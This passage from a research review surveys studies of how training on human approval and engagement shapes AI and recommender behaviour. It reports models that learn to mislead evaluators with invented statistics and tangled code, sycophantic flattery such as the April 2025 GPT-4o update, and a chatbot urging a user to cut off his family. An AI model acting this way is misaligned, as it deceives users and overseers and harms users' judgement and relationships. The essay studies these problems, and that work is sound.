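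Williams and colleagues argue that this is enough to matter, since at least a small minority of users plausibly give such feedback. They add that a test with real users would be expensive and, in settings such as drug use, might be unethical. Their case that such a minority exists seems strong. But real feedback is sparser than simulated feedback, and the researchers found that language models were very bad at imitating users who rate only occasionally. A rare pattern may be harder to learn from occasional ratings than from a rating on every reply.

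### Convincing human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, did use real people, in a less alarming setting. They asked whether RLHF makes a model more accurate, or only better at persuading people that it is accurate. To separate the two, they distinguished three measures of an answer:

- R* is whether the answer is actually correct.
- R^human is whether a person with limited time judges it correct.
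- R^train is the automatic score used in training, which stands in for the person's judgement.

Training raises R^train. The developer hopes that R* will rise too, but R^human can rise without it if the automatic score shares people's weaknesses.

The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write short programs. For the reading task, they tried a task-specific reward model trained on human judgements of similar answers and arguments, and a general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from different chatbots. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded the model for writing programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. A pilot study had found that people checking programs also relied on a few simple tests.

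The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program in Python to judge the model's answers. The readers had three minutes per question and the programmers had ten. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and no participant knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and training score | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
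|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, while the share of correct answers barely changed. Each reading question had only two possible answers, so evaluators who were wrong 58.5% of the time did worse than chance.

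Laziness doesn't seem to explain the rise in evaluators' error rates. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and programmers spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540 before. Error rates rose for between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and the training score, so the result was not due to a few gullible evaluators.

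The answers were harder to check after RLHF. Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were consistent and supported by invented statistics or selected quotations. The programming model wrote tangled code with fewer functions, so evaluators could no longer follow the logic and had to rely on their own tests. Its wrong programs could pass all the tests an evaluator wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests.

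When Wen and colleagues trained on R* itself, which rewards actual correctness, accuracy improved and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often. This points to the flawed training score as the cause, since the training procedure produced better answers when the score rewarded correctness.

The programming result is less surprising than it looks, because the researchers rewarded the model for passing easy tests and it learned to pass them. The reading result with the general reward model is stronger evidence, because its feedback came from Chatbot Arena, a standard source that nobody designed to encourage deception. Both experiments used models with about seven billion parameters and evaluators in a hurry. Experts with plenty of time might have caught more errors, but developers can't afford to have experts check everything, and users who click thumbs-up are often in more of a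 hurry than the evaluators were.

### Competing for an audience

Companies also use language models to write advertisements, speeches and posts that are meant to beat a competitor's. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to compete in this way. Each model wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign speeches for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. The researchers instructed the models to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article.

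An audience of twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, read two versions of each text and picked the one they preferred. In one training method, the model learned to imitate the majority's choice. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments on the two versions. The researchers then tested the models on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles, and used GPT-4o to look for harmful content.

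The next table gives the results for text feedback. The gain in win rate is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate | Share of texts with harmful content, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation 5.7% → 7.2%; populism 26.7% → 29.9% |
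| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation 5.1% → 6.4%; populism 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation 1.7% → 4.8%; unsafe encouragement 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation 7.8% → 5.5%; unsafe encouragement 1.0% → 1.4% |

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell by more than a quarter. The changes were often small departures from the source. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, though the product description never mentioned silicone. One post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 when the article reported at least 78.

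The paper's headline figures make the effect look larger and more consistent than it is. The best known, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is a real increase but from a low base, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those numbers come from different training methods. When Llama was trained to imitate the majority's choice, it gained 6.3 points in sales and misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. When it was trained with text feedback, it gained 5.9 points and misrepresentation rose by 14.0%. The abstract's election figures combine results from two different models.

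The definitions are also fairly crude. "Disinformation" means any number that doesn't appear in the source, and "populism" means charged phrases such as "take back" or "fight for the people". A speech can contain those phrases without deceiving anyone. El and Zou count the phrases as misalignment because they tend to oversimplify issues and set groups against each other, but many campaign managers would disagree.

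The researchers repeated the experiments with a different simulated audience, giving each member an age, sex, education, income and type of home area instead of a short biography. Populism and misrepresentation rose again, by averages of 19.3% and 18.0%, but election disinformation did not change on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. So what the model learns depends a good deal on who is judging it, even when the same language model simulates every judge.

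One result carried over to real people. In a survey, 38 participants compared pairs of sales pitches from Llama before and after training with text feedback. They chose the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the rate in the simulation. The statistical test treats all 925 choices as independent, although each participant made about 25 of them, so it probably overstates the certainty. The survey also didn't test whether the winning pitches were honest or whether buyers would have noticed. El and Zou suggest that real audiences might penalise invented facts, because they know things that simulated audiences don't.

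Some commercial safeguards already exist. When the researchers tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, it rejected the election task but accepted the sales and social media tasks.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

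OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably made the shift towards sycophancy worse.

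This is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake, and the company changed several things at once, so nobody can tell from the account how much the thumbs-up data contributed. But the mechanism OpenAI describes is the one one would expect from the experiments. The account also shows that adding a reward signal can do damage by weakening the influence of the others, even if the new signal is useful by itself. OpenAI points out, for example, that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

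OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. The model generally did well on the company's standard tests of abilities and behaviour, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with those of other users, the group seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

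The A/B test was a poor check for this fault because it measured much the same thing as the training. If a model has learned to get more approval by flattering people, it will look better in a test of whether people approve. The experts' unease was the only evidence that didn't come from users' approval or from tests built for other problems. Wen and colleagues had warned seven months earlier that developers might miss such failures even when they inspect answers themselves, because they can be misled too. OpenAI's experts did notice something, perhaps because flattery is easier to detect than a subtle error in a program.

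*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, reproduces part of OpenAI's first statement. In that statement, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The company later promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, and to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

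Not all sycophancy can be attributed to user feedback. Williams and colleagues note that models may also learn it from human writing before they are trained on feedback, and that researchers don't know how much comes from each source. The experiments and the GPT-4o update are good evidence that training on approval can increase sycophancy, and can produce worse behaviour when deception or encouragement earns higher ratings.

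None of these studies measured whether people's values changed. The simulated users had no values that could outlast a conversation. Wen's evaluators judged each question once, so a misled evaluator left with a false belief about a passage but probably the same values. Williams and colleagues used the term "feedback gaming" for this reason. They reserve "feedback tampering" for deeper and more lasting influence, such as changing a user's preferences or values, and they thought their models were mostly exploiting what users already rewarded.

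## Does optimising for engagement change what people want, or only what they choose?

The chatbots in those experiments learned from ratings, which people give deliberately, whereas social media feeds learn mostly from engagement, which people produce just by using the product. Someone who plays a video to the end adds to their viewing time whether they liked it, disliked it or fell asleep.

### How a feed ranks posts and learns from the result

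A recommender system chooses what to show each user. On X, formerly Twitter, around 42 million daily users create some 400 million posts a day but read only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The system removes illegal posts and selects a set of candidates, partly from accounts the user follows.
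2. A model predicts how likely the user is to engage with each candidate. In April 2023, Twitter predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) describe in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*.
3. The system gives each prediction a weight, adds them up and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top, with advertisements in between.
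4. The platform records what the user does, and developers retrain the model on that record.

The weights a feed gives to predicted reactions can affect its ranking more than the predictions themselves. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports that X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking one post and a 1% chance of replying to it. With a weight of 1 for likes and 27 for replies, the post scores 0.20 + 0.27 = 0.47. A second post, with a 5% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, scores 0.05 + 0.81 = 0.86. The second post ranks higher, although the user is four times as likely to like the first.

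The record in step 4 covers only posts that the system chose to show. Someone who sees more arguments will probably reply to more of them, and the retrained model will then predict more such replies. The record would look the same whether the user was already interested in arguments or the feed created that interest. Repeated retraining can also lead a system that ranks one item at a time to optimise for long-term engagement (see the earlier discussion of horizons).

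### Two selves who share one record of clicks

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host. A guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, so the host refills it, but the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been fine.

Their model splits each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, taking into account what the impulsive self is likely to do. The model has four parameters:

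- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as that self is interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could have done in the time an item takes.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested.
- *p* is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, which the paper calls "moreishness".

The reflective self wants 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. The impulsive self then prolongs the session by an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) items, each of which costs the user *W* in lost time. This gives two formulas:

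Session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective self never opens the app. In the next table, *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, so the reflective self always wants five items.

| Moreishness *p* | Extra items | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
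| 0.75 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.833 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | (would be 9) | 0, user stays away | 0 (would be −4) |

As moreishness rises from 0 to 0.833, the session doubles in length and the user's benefit disappears. A platform that tracks session length would see it rise steadily until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises engagement always leaves the user with no net benefit. They suggest this is why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

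Better content also lengthens sessions. If *p* stays at 0 while *q* rises to 0.875, the user views eight items and gets a benefit of 8. The user in the third row of the table also views eight items but gets a benefit of only 2, so the platform can't distinguish the two users by session length alone.

Tempting items may also be worth more, so moreishness isn't always bad. Suppose *v* = 2 + *p*, with everything else as before. The benefit then rises from 5 to about 6.5 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.55. After that it falls, reaching zero when *p* is about 0.9, where the average session is more than 14 items long. Engagement, like sweetness in the earlier example, is therefore a good proxy for benefit over only part of the range.

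The model assumes a platform that only wants to make its users happy. The harm comes from treating what people do as evidence of what they want, so removing the profit motive would not by itself prevent it. The model also treats what users prefer on reflection as what they really want. That seems right for someone who regrets wasting an evening, but people can judge their own pleasures too harshly, and they may give survey answers that sound respectable rather than true ones.

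Neither self changes in this model, so it describes only the exploitation of existing preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish moreishness from addiction, in which past consumption alters what a person gets from later consumption.

### Three explanations for more viewing

Suppose a retired teacher used to watch 20 minutes of political videos each evening and, after a year on a new feed, watches an hour. The feed may have served values she already had, by finding good programmes on subjects she cares about. It may have exploited her impulses, so that she keeps watching and regrets it. Or it may have changed her values, so that she now cares more about seeing the other side humiliated than about hearing a fair argument. Her viewing time alone can't distinguish these cases, but other evidence could.

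| Evidence | Values served | Impulses exploited | Values changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does she endorse her viewing on reflection? | Yes | No | Yes, by her new standards |
| Have her standards moved away from those of similar people without the feed? | No | No | Yes |
| What happens to her standards when the feed stops? | They stay as they were | They stay as they were | The new ones last for at least a while |

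A satisfaction survey could reveal that a feed is exploiting a user, but it couldn't show whether the feed has served her values or changed them. To find out, researchers would have to measure people's values, randomly assign some of them to use the feed, and then measure everyone's values again, ideally with another measurement after the feed is removed. They would also have to ask about beliefs separately, since a change in beliefs can look like a change in values.

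Platforms already collect some evidence of what users want, as well as what they choose. For example, they ask how interested a user is in a post, or offer a button for seeing fewer posts like it. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven major platforms, who agreed that using such surveys in ranking can improve user retention. Return visits might also be evidence of what users want, because in the two-selves model the reflective self decides whether to open the app. But in practice, people also open apps out of habit.

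### Simulated users whose preferences move

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated the third possibility. It represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle and started everyone near 130 degrees. At each step, users picked an item from a list, then shifted towards preferences they expected the system to satisfy more easily. The researchers designed the simulation so that users were more predictable when their preferences were near 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting their preferences towards either point.

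One recommender maximised immediate engagement, while another used reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement. The researchers scored each recommender's choices against three sets of user preferences: those users had at the time, those they started with, and the "natural" preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by natural preferences |
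|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender shifted users' preferences away from where they started and concentrated them in one region. It got the most engagement, but its choices had almost no value when judged by users' initial preferences. The short-sighted recommender had the same effect to a lesser degree.

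The researchers created the version with a penalty by adding the other two scores to its objective, with equal weight. This kept users much closer to their initial and natural preferences. The paper calls the loss of engagement slight, but it was about 30%, which would be a large loss for a company. The method also penalises welcome changes, such as a growing taste for difficult music, unless designers have listed them as safe.

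The penalty requires an estimate of how a system would change people's preferences before anyone has deployed it. The researchers trained a model to make that estimate from records of simulated users' choices. A recommender trained using the model's estimates scored 15.52 on the three scores combined, almost as well as the 16.05 for one trained with direct access to the simulated users.

Real people would be harder to model. Carroll and colleagues assumed that they knew how preferences lead to choices, and they acknowledge that they chose a set-up in which manipulation is rewarded. Their "preferences" are also momentary tastes, which are little evidence of deeper values. The simulation shows how an engagement objective could reward changing people's preferences, but not how often real feeds change them.

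### What Twitter amplified and what users wanted

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues compared two feeds for each of 806 Twitter users. One held the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them, and the other held the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. The users said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The researchers measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much tweets in the chronological feed varied. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about the opposing side, by 0.17. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75.

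Overall, users wanted the algorithm's tweets very slightly more than those in a chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Earlier tests at Twitter had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. The algorithm seems to have exploited people's impulses when choosing political tweets, but otherwise seems to have served them at least as well as a chronological feed.

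The researchers then reranked the same tweets by what each user said they wanted. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side. It reduced hostility towards the user's own side but not towards the other side. Giving people what they say they want may shield them from disagreement. The researchers were able to avoid this by breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets, though they had only about 20 tweets per user to work with.

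To compare feeds directly with users' values, Epstein and colleagues asked 715 American X users in September and October 2024 about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security, and used a language model to find the same values in posts. On a scale from −1 to 1, people's values had an average correlation of 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, and −0.15 with those the algorithm amplified. This second correlation was more negative for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication it was slightly positive for Republicans.

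Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are part of the reason. People tended to like and repost content that matched their values, but the content they replied to matched less well, perhaps because they were arguing with it. A system that gives replies a high weight would then show people more content to argue with. The researchers haven't tested this explanation causally, and the data on replies are limited: only 6.8% of engagement events were replies, and the analysis of individual behaviour covered 961 events from 149 people.

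Both studies compare a feed with what people want or value at one point in time. They are evidence that people's choices can make a feed match their values less closely, but they can't show whether those values then change to match the feed.

### Field experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Researchers have altered the feeds of real users to find out whether feeds change people. Many of these experiments measure affective polarisation, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and towards the other one. Participants typically rate how warmly they feel towards each party on a scale from 0 to 100.

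During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (George Washington University, 2023) reports that these users spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content and, on Facebook, less uncivil content. Yet in surveys up to three months after the experiment began, the researchers found no significant change in affective polarisation, views on issues or political knowledge (Princeton University, 2023).

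Another experiment removed reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds for three months. George Washington University's *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports that these users saw much less political news, clicked less and knew less about the news, with no detectable change in their beliefs or opinions. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) likewise concluded, in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, that feeds full of sources that shared users' views were not polarizing them.

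### Field experiments on X

Experiments on X did find effects. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reordered users' X feeds for ten days without the company's help. Their browser tool used AI to spot posts that expressed extreme hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for violence. The tool moved these posts down the feed for some users and up for others.

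The ten-day experiment involved 1,256 people during the 2024 election campaign. Those who saw fewer hostile posts felt warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more felt colder. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that the shift was about as large as the usual change in the United States over three years. University of Washington's *Study shows feed reordering can lower partisan hostility without removing posts* (2026) adds that the shift occurred across political affiliations. The experiment was too short to show whether the feelings would last.

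In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Some users had to switch feeds and others kept the one they already used, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

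Switching users from a chronological feed to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved an index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on attitudes. Neither switch affected party loyalty or affective polarisation.

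A small sample is unlikely to explain why turning off the algorithmic feed had no effect. That comparison included 3,759 people, about three times as many as the 1,206 who started on the chronological feed.

### Why the results differ

One possible explanation is that the algorithm changes which accounts people follow. Gauthier and colleagues found that it led people new to the algorithmic feed to follow more conservative activists. Even their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts. People who turned the algorithm off kept following the accounts they had found through it, which preserved much of its influence. If the same happened on Facebook and Instagram, the Meta experiments could have missed an effect that had occurred years earlier. But Gauthier and colleagues couldn't rule out another explanation, that people who had chosen a chronological feed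 respond differently to an algorithm.

The experiments also changed different things. Piccardi and colleagues moved one kind of hostile post and left the rest of the feed largely unchanged. Switching to X's algorithm showed users more posts from activists and more entertainment, but fewer posts from news organisations. Some of these changes may have offset others. Platforms and their owners' aims also differ. X's algorithm in 2023 favoured conservative content, so its effect is a poor guide to the effect of a feed that amplifies both sides.

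It also matters when and how people were asked. Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt about their opponents after each tweet, while the Meta researchers asked about their general attitudes weeks or months later, when momentary irritation could have faded. Seven weeks is a short time to change an allegiance someone has held for decades. University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues shift more easily than deeper political identities.

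Values may change even more slowly, and none of these field experiments tracked them. A person can change their mind about the Trump investigations because they believe new things about the evidence, while caring as much as before about the rule of law. Policy priorities are closer to values, and turning on X's algorithm did shift them, but someone may rank immigration higher simply because they have seen more posts about it. The experiments give good evidence that engagement ranking changes what people see and choose, and some evidence that it changes their opinions, but they don't show whether it changes what people want in any deeper sense.

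Even a long experiment that measured values could miss effects that reach everyone at once. If the algorithm spreads angry posts further, politicians and journalists may learn to write angrily, and people with chronological feeds will read those posts too. Suppose this raises everyone's hostility by 10 points, and using the algorithmic feed adds 1 more. An experiment that compares users with and without the algorithm will find a difference of only 1 point, because the 10-point rise is the same in both groups.

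## Do conversations with chatbots change people's values?

A chatbot has more chances than a social media feed to affect what someone cares about. A feed chooses among posts that other people have written, while a chatbot writes each answer for one user, often about that user's own quarrels and plans, and many people go back to the same one for months. Researchers have studied chatbot users in short experiments, month-long trials and records of real conversations, but they have mostly measured beliefs, intentions and attachment, which can change while a person's values stay the same.

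### Advice after a quarrel

People often ask chatbots who was right in an argument. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how 11 leading models answer such questions and how the answers affect users. Counting only answers that took a clear position, they measured the share that explicitly approved of what the user had done.

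On general requests for advice, human advisers approved 39% of the time, and the models approved far more often. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had voted that all these posters were in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases. When given statements about harmful acts, such as deceiving someone, the models approved 47% of the time.

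*Science* published a later version of the study in March 2026. According to The Decoder, it found that models validate users' actions 49% more often than humans do. This very probably means 49 percentage points, because the preprint's average of 47% is also a difference in points. The preprint's chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate of 39%, so the models approved about 86% of the time. If the human rate is also 39% in the *Science* version, an increase of 49 points would put the models at 88%, while a relative increase of 49% would put them at about 58%.

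However, these rates leave out answers that took no clear position. A typical model took a clear position on only 885 of the 3,027 general questions, so it explicitly approved of the user's actions in roughly a quarter of all its answers. Cheng and colleagues also counted implicit approval, and report that the models still looked sycophantic.

Two experiments with a total of 1,604 people measured how sycophancy affects users. In the first, 804 participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute, then read an AI reply that either approved of their behaviour or agreed with the human verdict against them. In the second, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot over eight rounds. Everyone then answered questions on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows how the answers of participants who received sycophantic replies differed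 from those of the other participants.

| Measure | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 (62% higher) | +1.04 (25% higher) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 (28% lower) | −0.49 (10% lower) |
| Rated quality of the answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |

Repairing the relationship could mean apologising, putting things right or changing one's behaviour. Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. The effects hardly changed when the researchers accounted for personality, age and attitudes to AI, so they don't seem to be confined to unusually gullible people. The version in *Science* covers three experiments and 2,405 participants. The Decoder reports that a neutral, machine-like tone made no difference in those experiments, nor did knowing that an AI had written the answer.

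The preprint's experiments compared sycophantic with non-sycophantic AI advice, but had no group that got no advice. Some of the difference may therefore come from the non-sycophantic chatbot persuading people that they had behaved badly. The difference would still matter to anyone choosing between the two chatbots, but the results don't show how much flattery alone changed people.

The participants' values may not have changed at all, since a man who decides that he owes his brother no apology may still think that people should apologise when they are in the wrong. The sycophantic AI mentioned the other person in the dispute less often and was less likely to discuss that person's point of view, so participants may have seen less to feel sorry about. Cheng and colleagues measured a belief about one quarrel, and an intention that followed from it, soon after a single exchange.

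### How agreement can entrench a false belief

The effect of one flattering answer may wear off, but the effects can accumulate when a chatbot keeps agreeing. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) studied this with a simulation, to explain why some people became certain of outlandish ideas after long conversations with a chatbot. A support group, the Human Line Project, has documented almost 300 such cases. In one, Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe that he was living in a false universe.

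The simulated user is an ideal reasoner who is unsure about a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that vaccines are dangerous, she says so with a probability of 60%.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two pieces of evidence.
3. It tells her about one of them. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one picks whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated. In the basic version, it can also make evidence up.
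4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. She assumes that the chatbot is impartial.

In the simulation, vaccines are safe, and each piece of real evidence has a 60% chance of pointing to the right answer. By Bayes' rule, a report multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 1.5 (0.6/0.4). A user who starts out 50% sure that vaccines are dangerous becomes 60% sure after one report that they are. She becomes more than 99% sure once reports of danger outnumber reports of safety by twelve, since 1.5¹² is about 130. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral.

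They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy, defined as the share of responses chosen to please the user. Spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but became significantly more common when only 10% of responses were sycophantic. When every response was sycophantic, half of the simulated users became certain of the false answer and half of the true one, depending on the opinion they had first expressed. A chatbot that made up evidence at random, without trying to agree with the user, caused fewer spirals than a sycophantic one.

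Stopping the chatbot from inventing evidence did not solve the problem, and the reason can be worked out from the paper's numbers. Suppose a chatbot always tries to agree with the user but can report only real evidence. It has two pieces of evidence about vaccines, each with a 60% chance of pointing to "safe" and a 40% chance of pointing to "dangerous". If the user says that vaccines are dangerous, the chatbot can support her unless both pieces point to "safe", a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. If she says that they are safe, it reports evidence of danger only when both pieces point that way, a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%.

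| User's stated opinion | Chance that an impartial chatbot reports evidence of danger | Chance that an agreeable, truthful chatbot does |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines are dangerous | 40% | 64% |
| Vaccines are safe | 40% | 16% |

If the user thinks that vaccines are dangerous with probability *p*, the agreeable chatbot's next report will point to danger with probability 0.64*p* + 0.16(1 − *p*), which is more than one half once *p* is above about 71%. Three misleading reports in a row at the start would raise her *p* to 77%. From there, the agreeable chatbot tends to push her further into error, even though everything it tells her is true, while an impartial one would tend to bring her back.

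Chandra and colleagues also simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to work out how sycophantic it was. These users spiralled far less often, but still more often than users of an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of the answers were sycophantic. Above 50%, the flattery became obvious and they learned to discount it. Informed users did worse with a truthful sycophant than with one that invented evidence, probably because selective truth is harder to detect. Torres kept spiralling even after he came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him.

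The paper argues that if an ideal reasoner is vulnerable, we shouldn't be surprised that people are too. That seems right for beliefs, which are all the simulation covers. But the simulated user learns about vaccines only from the chatbot, while a real person can ask a doctor or a sceptical friend. This should make spirals rarer, at least until the person stops listening to anyone else. Torres, for example, cut ties with his family on his chatbot's advice.

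### A month with a friendly chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* reports a trial that followed people for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The warm versions joked, expressed feelings and an interest in getting closer to the user, and claimed to have had experiences of their own. The researchers made these versions by adding a pattern to the model's internal activity and varying its strength, rather than by giving the model written instructions.

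Researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version of a chatbot. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday, about either personal matters or British politics. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

In the first session, people found the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people tired of the warm chatbots and partly because they grew to like the cold ones. On average, people did not find the warm chatbots more helpful than the cold ones.

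Attachment, by contrast, grew. Each week, participants reported how sad they felt when conversations ended. Sadness was 6 points higher with warm chatbots, and it rose over the month in every group, slightly faster in the warm ones. Meanwhile, people felt less and less understood. By the end, those who had used warm chatbots were also about 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in future than those who had used cold ones. A single conversation had no detectable effect on this interest a month later.

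This is the split between liking and wanting mentioned earlier. It is also direct evidence that a chatbot can change a preference, in this case the preference for more of the same kind of product. Random assignment rules out the explanation that people who wanted companionship had chosen warmer chatbots.

Some of the evidence for attachment is less clear. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so the end of the trial may explain some of it. At the end, about 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and people were about twice as likely to do so after a month as after a single conversation. But on average they said goodbye about as often to cold chatbots as to warm ones.

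The researchers also found that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Some people would fall into this group by chance because both measures are noisy, so the comparison between chatbots is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one extra person showed this pattern. When people talked about personal matters to a warm chatbot, it was one extra person for every 11.

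Over the month, warm chatbots had no detectable effect on emotional health (combining depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (combining loneliness and social contact). They improved people's mood straight after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the weeks. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. Giving the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes.

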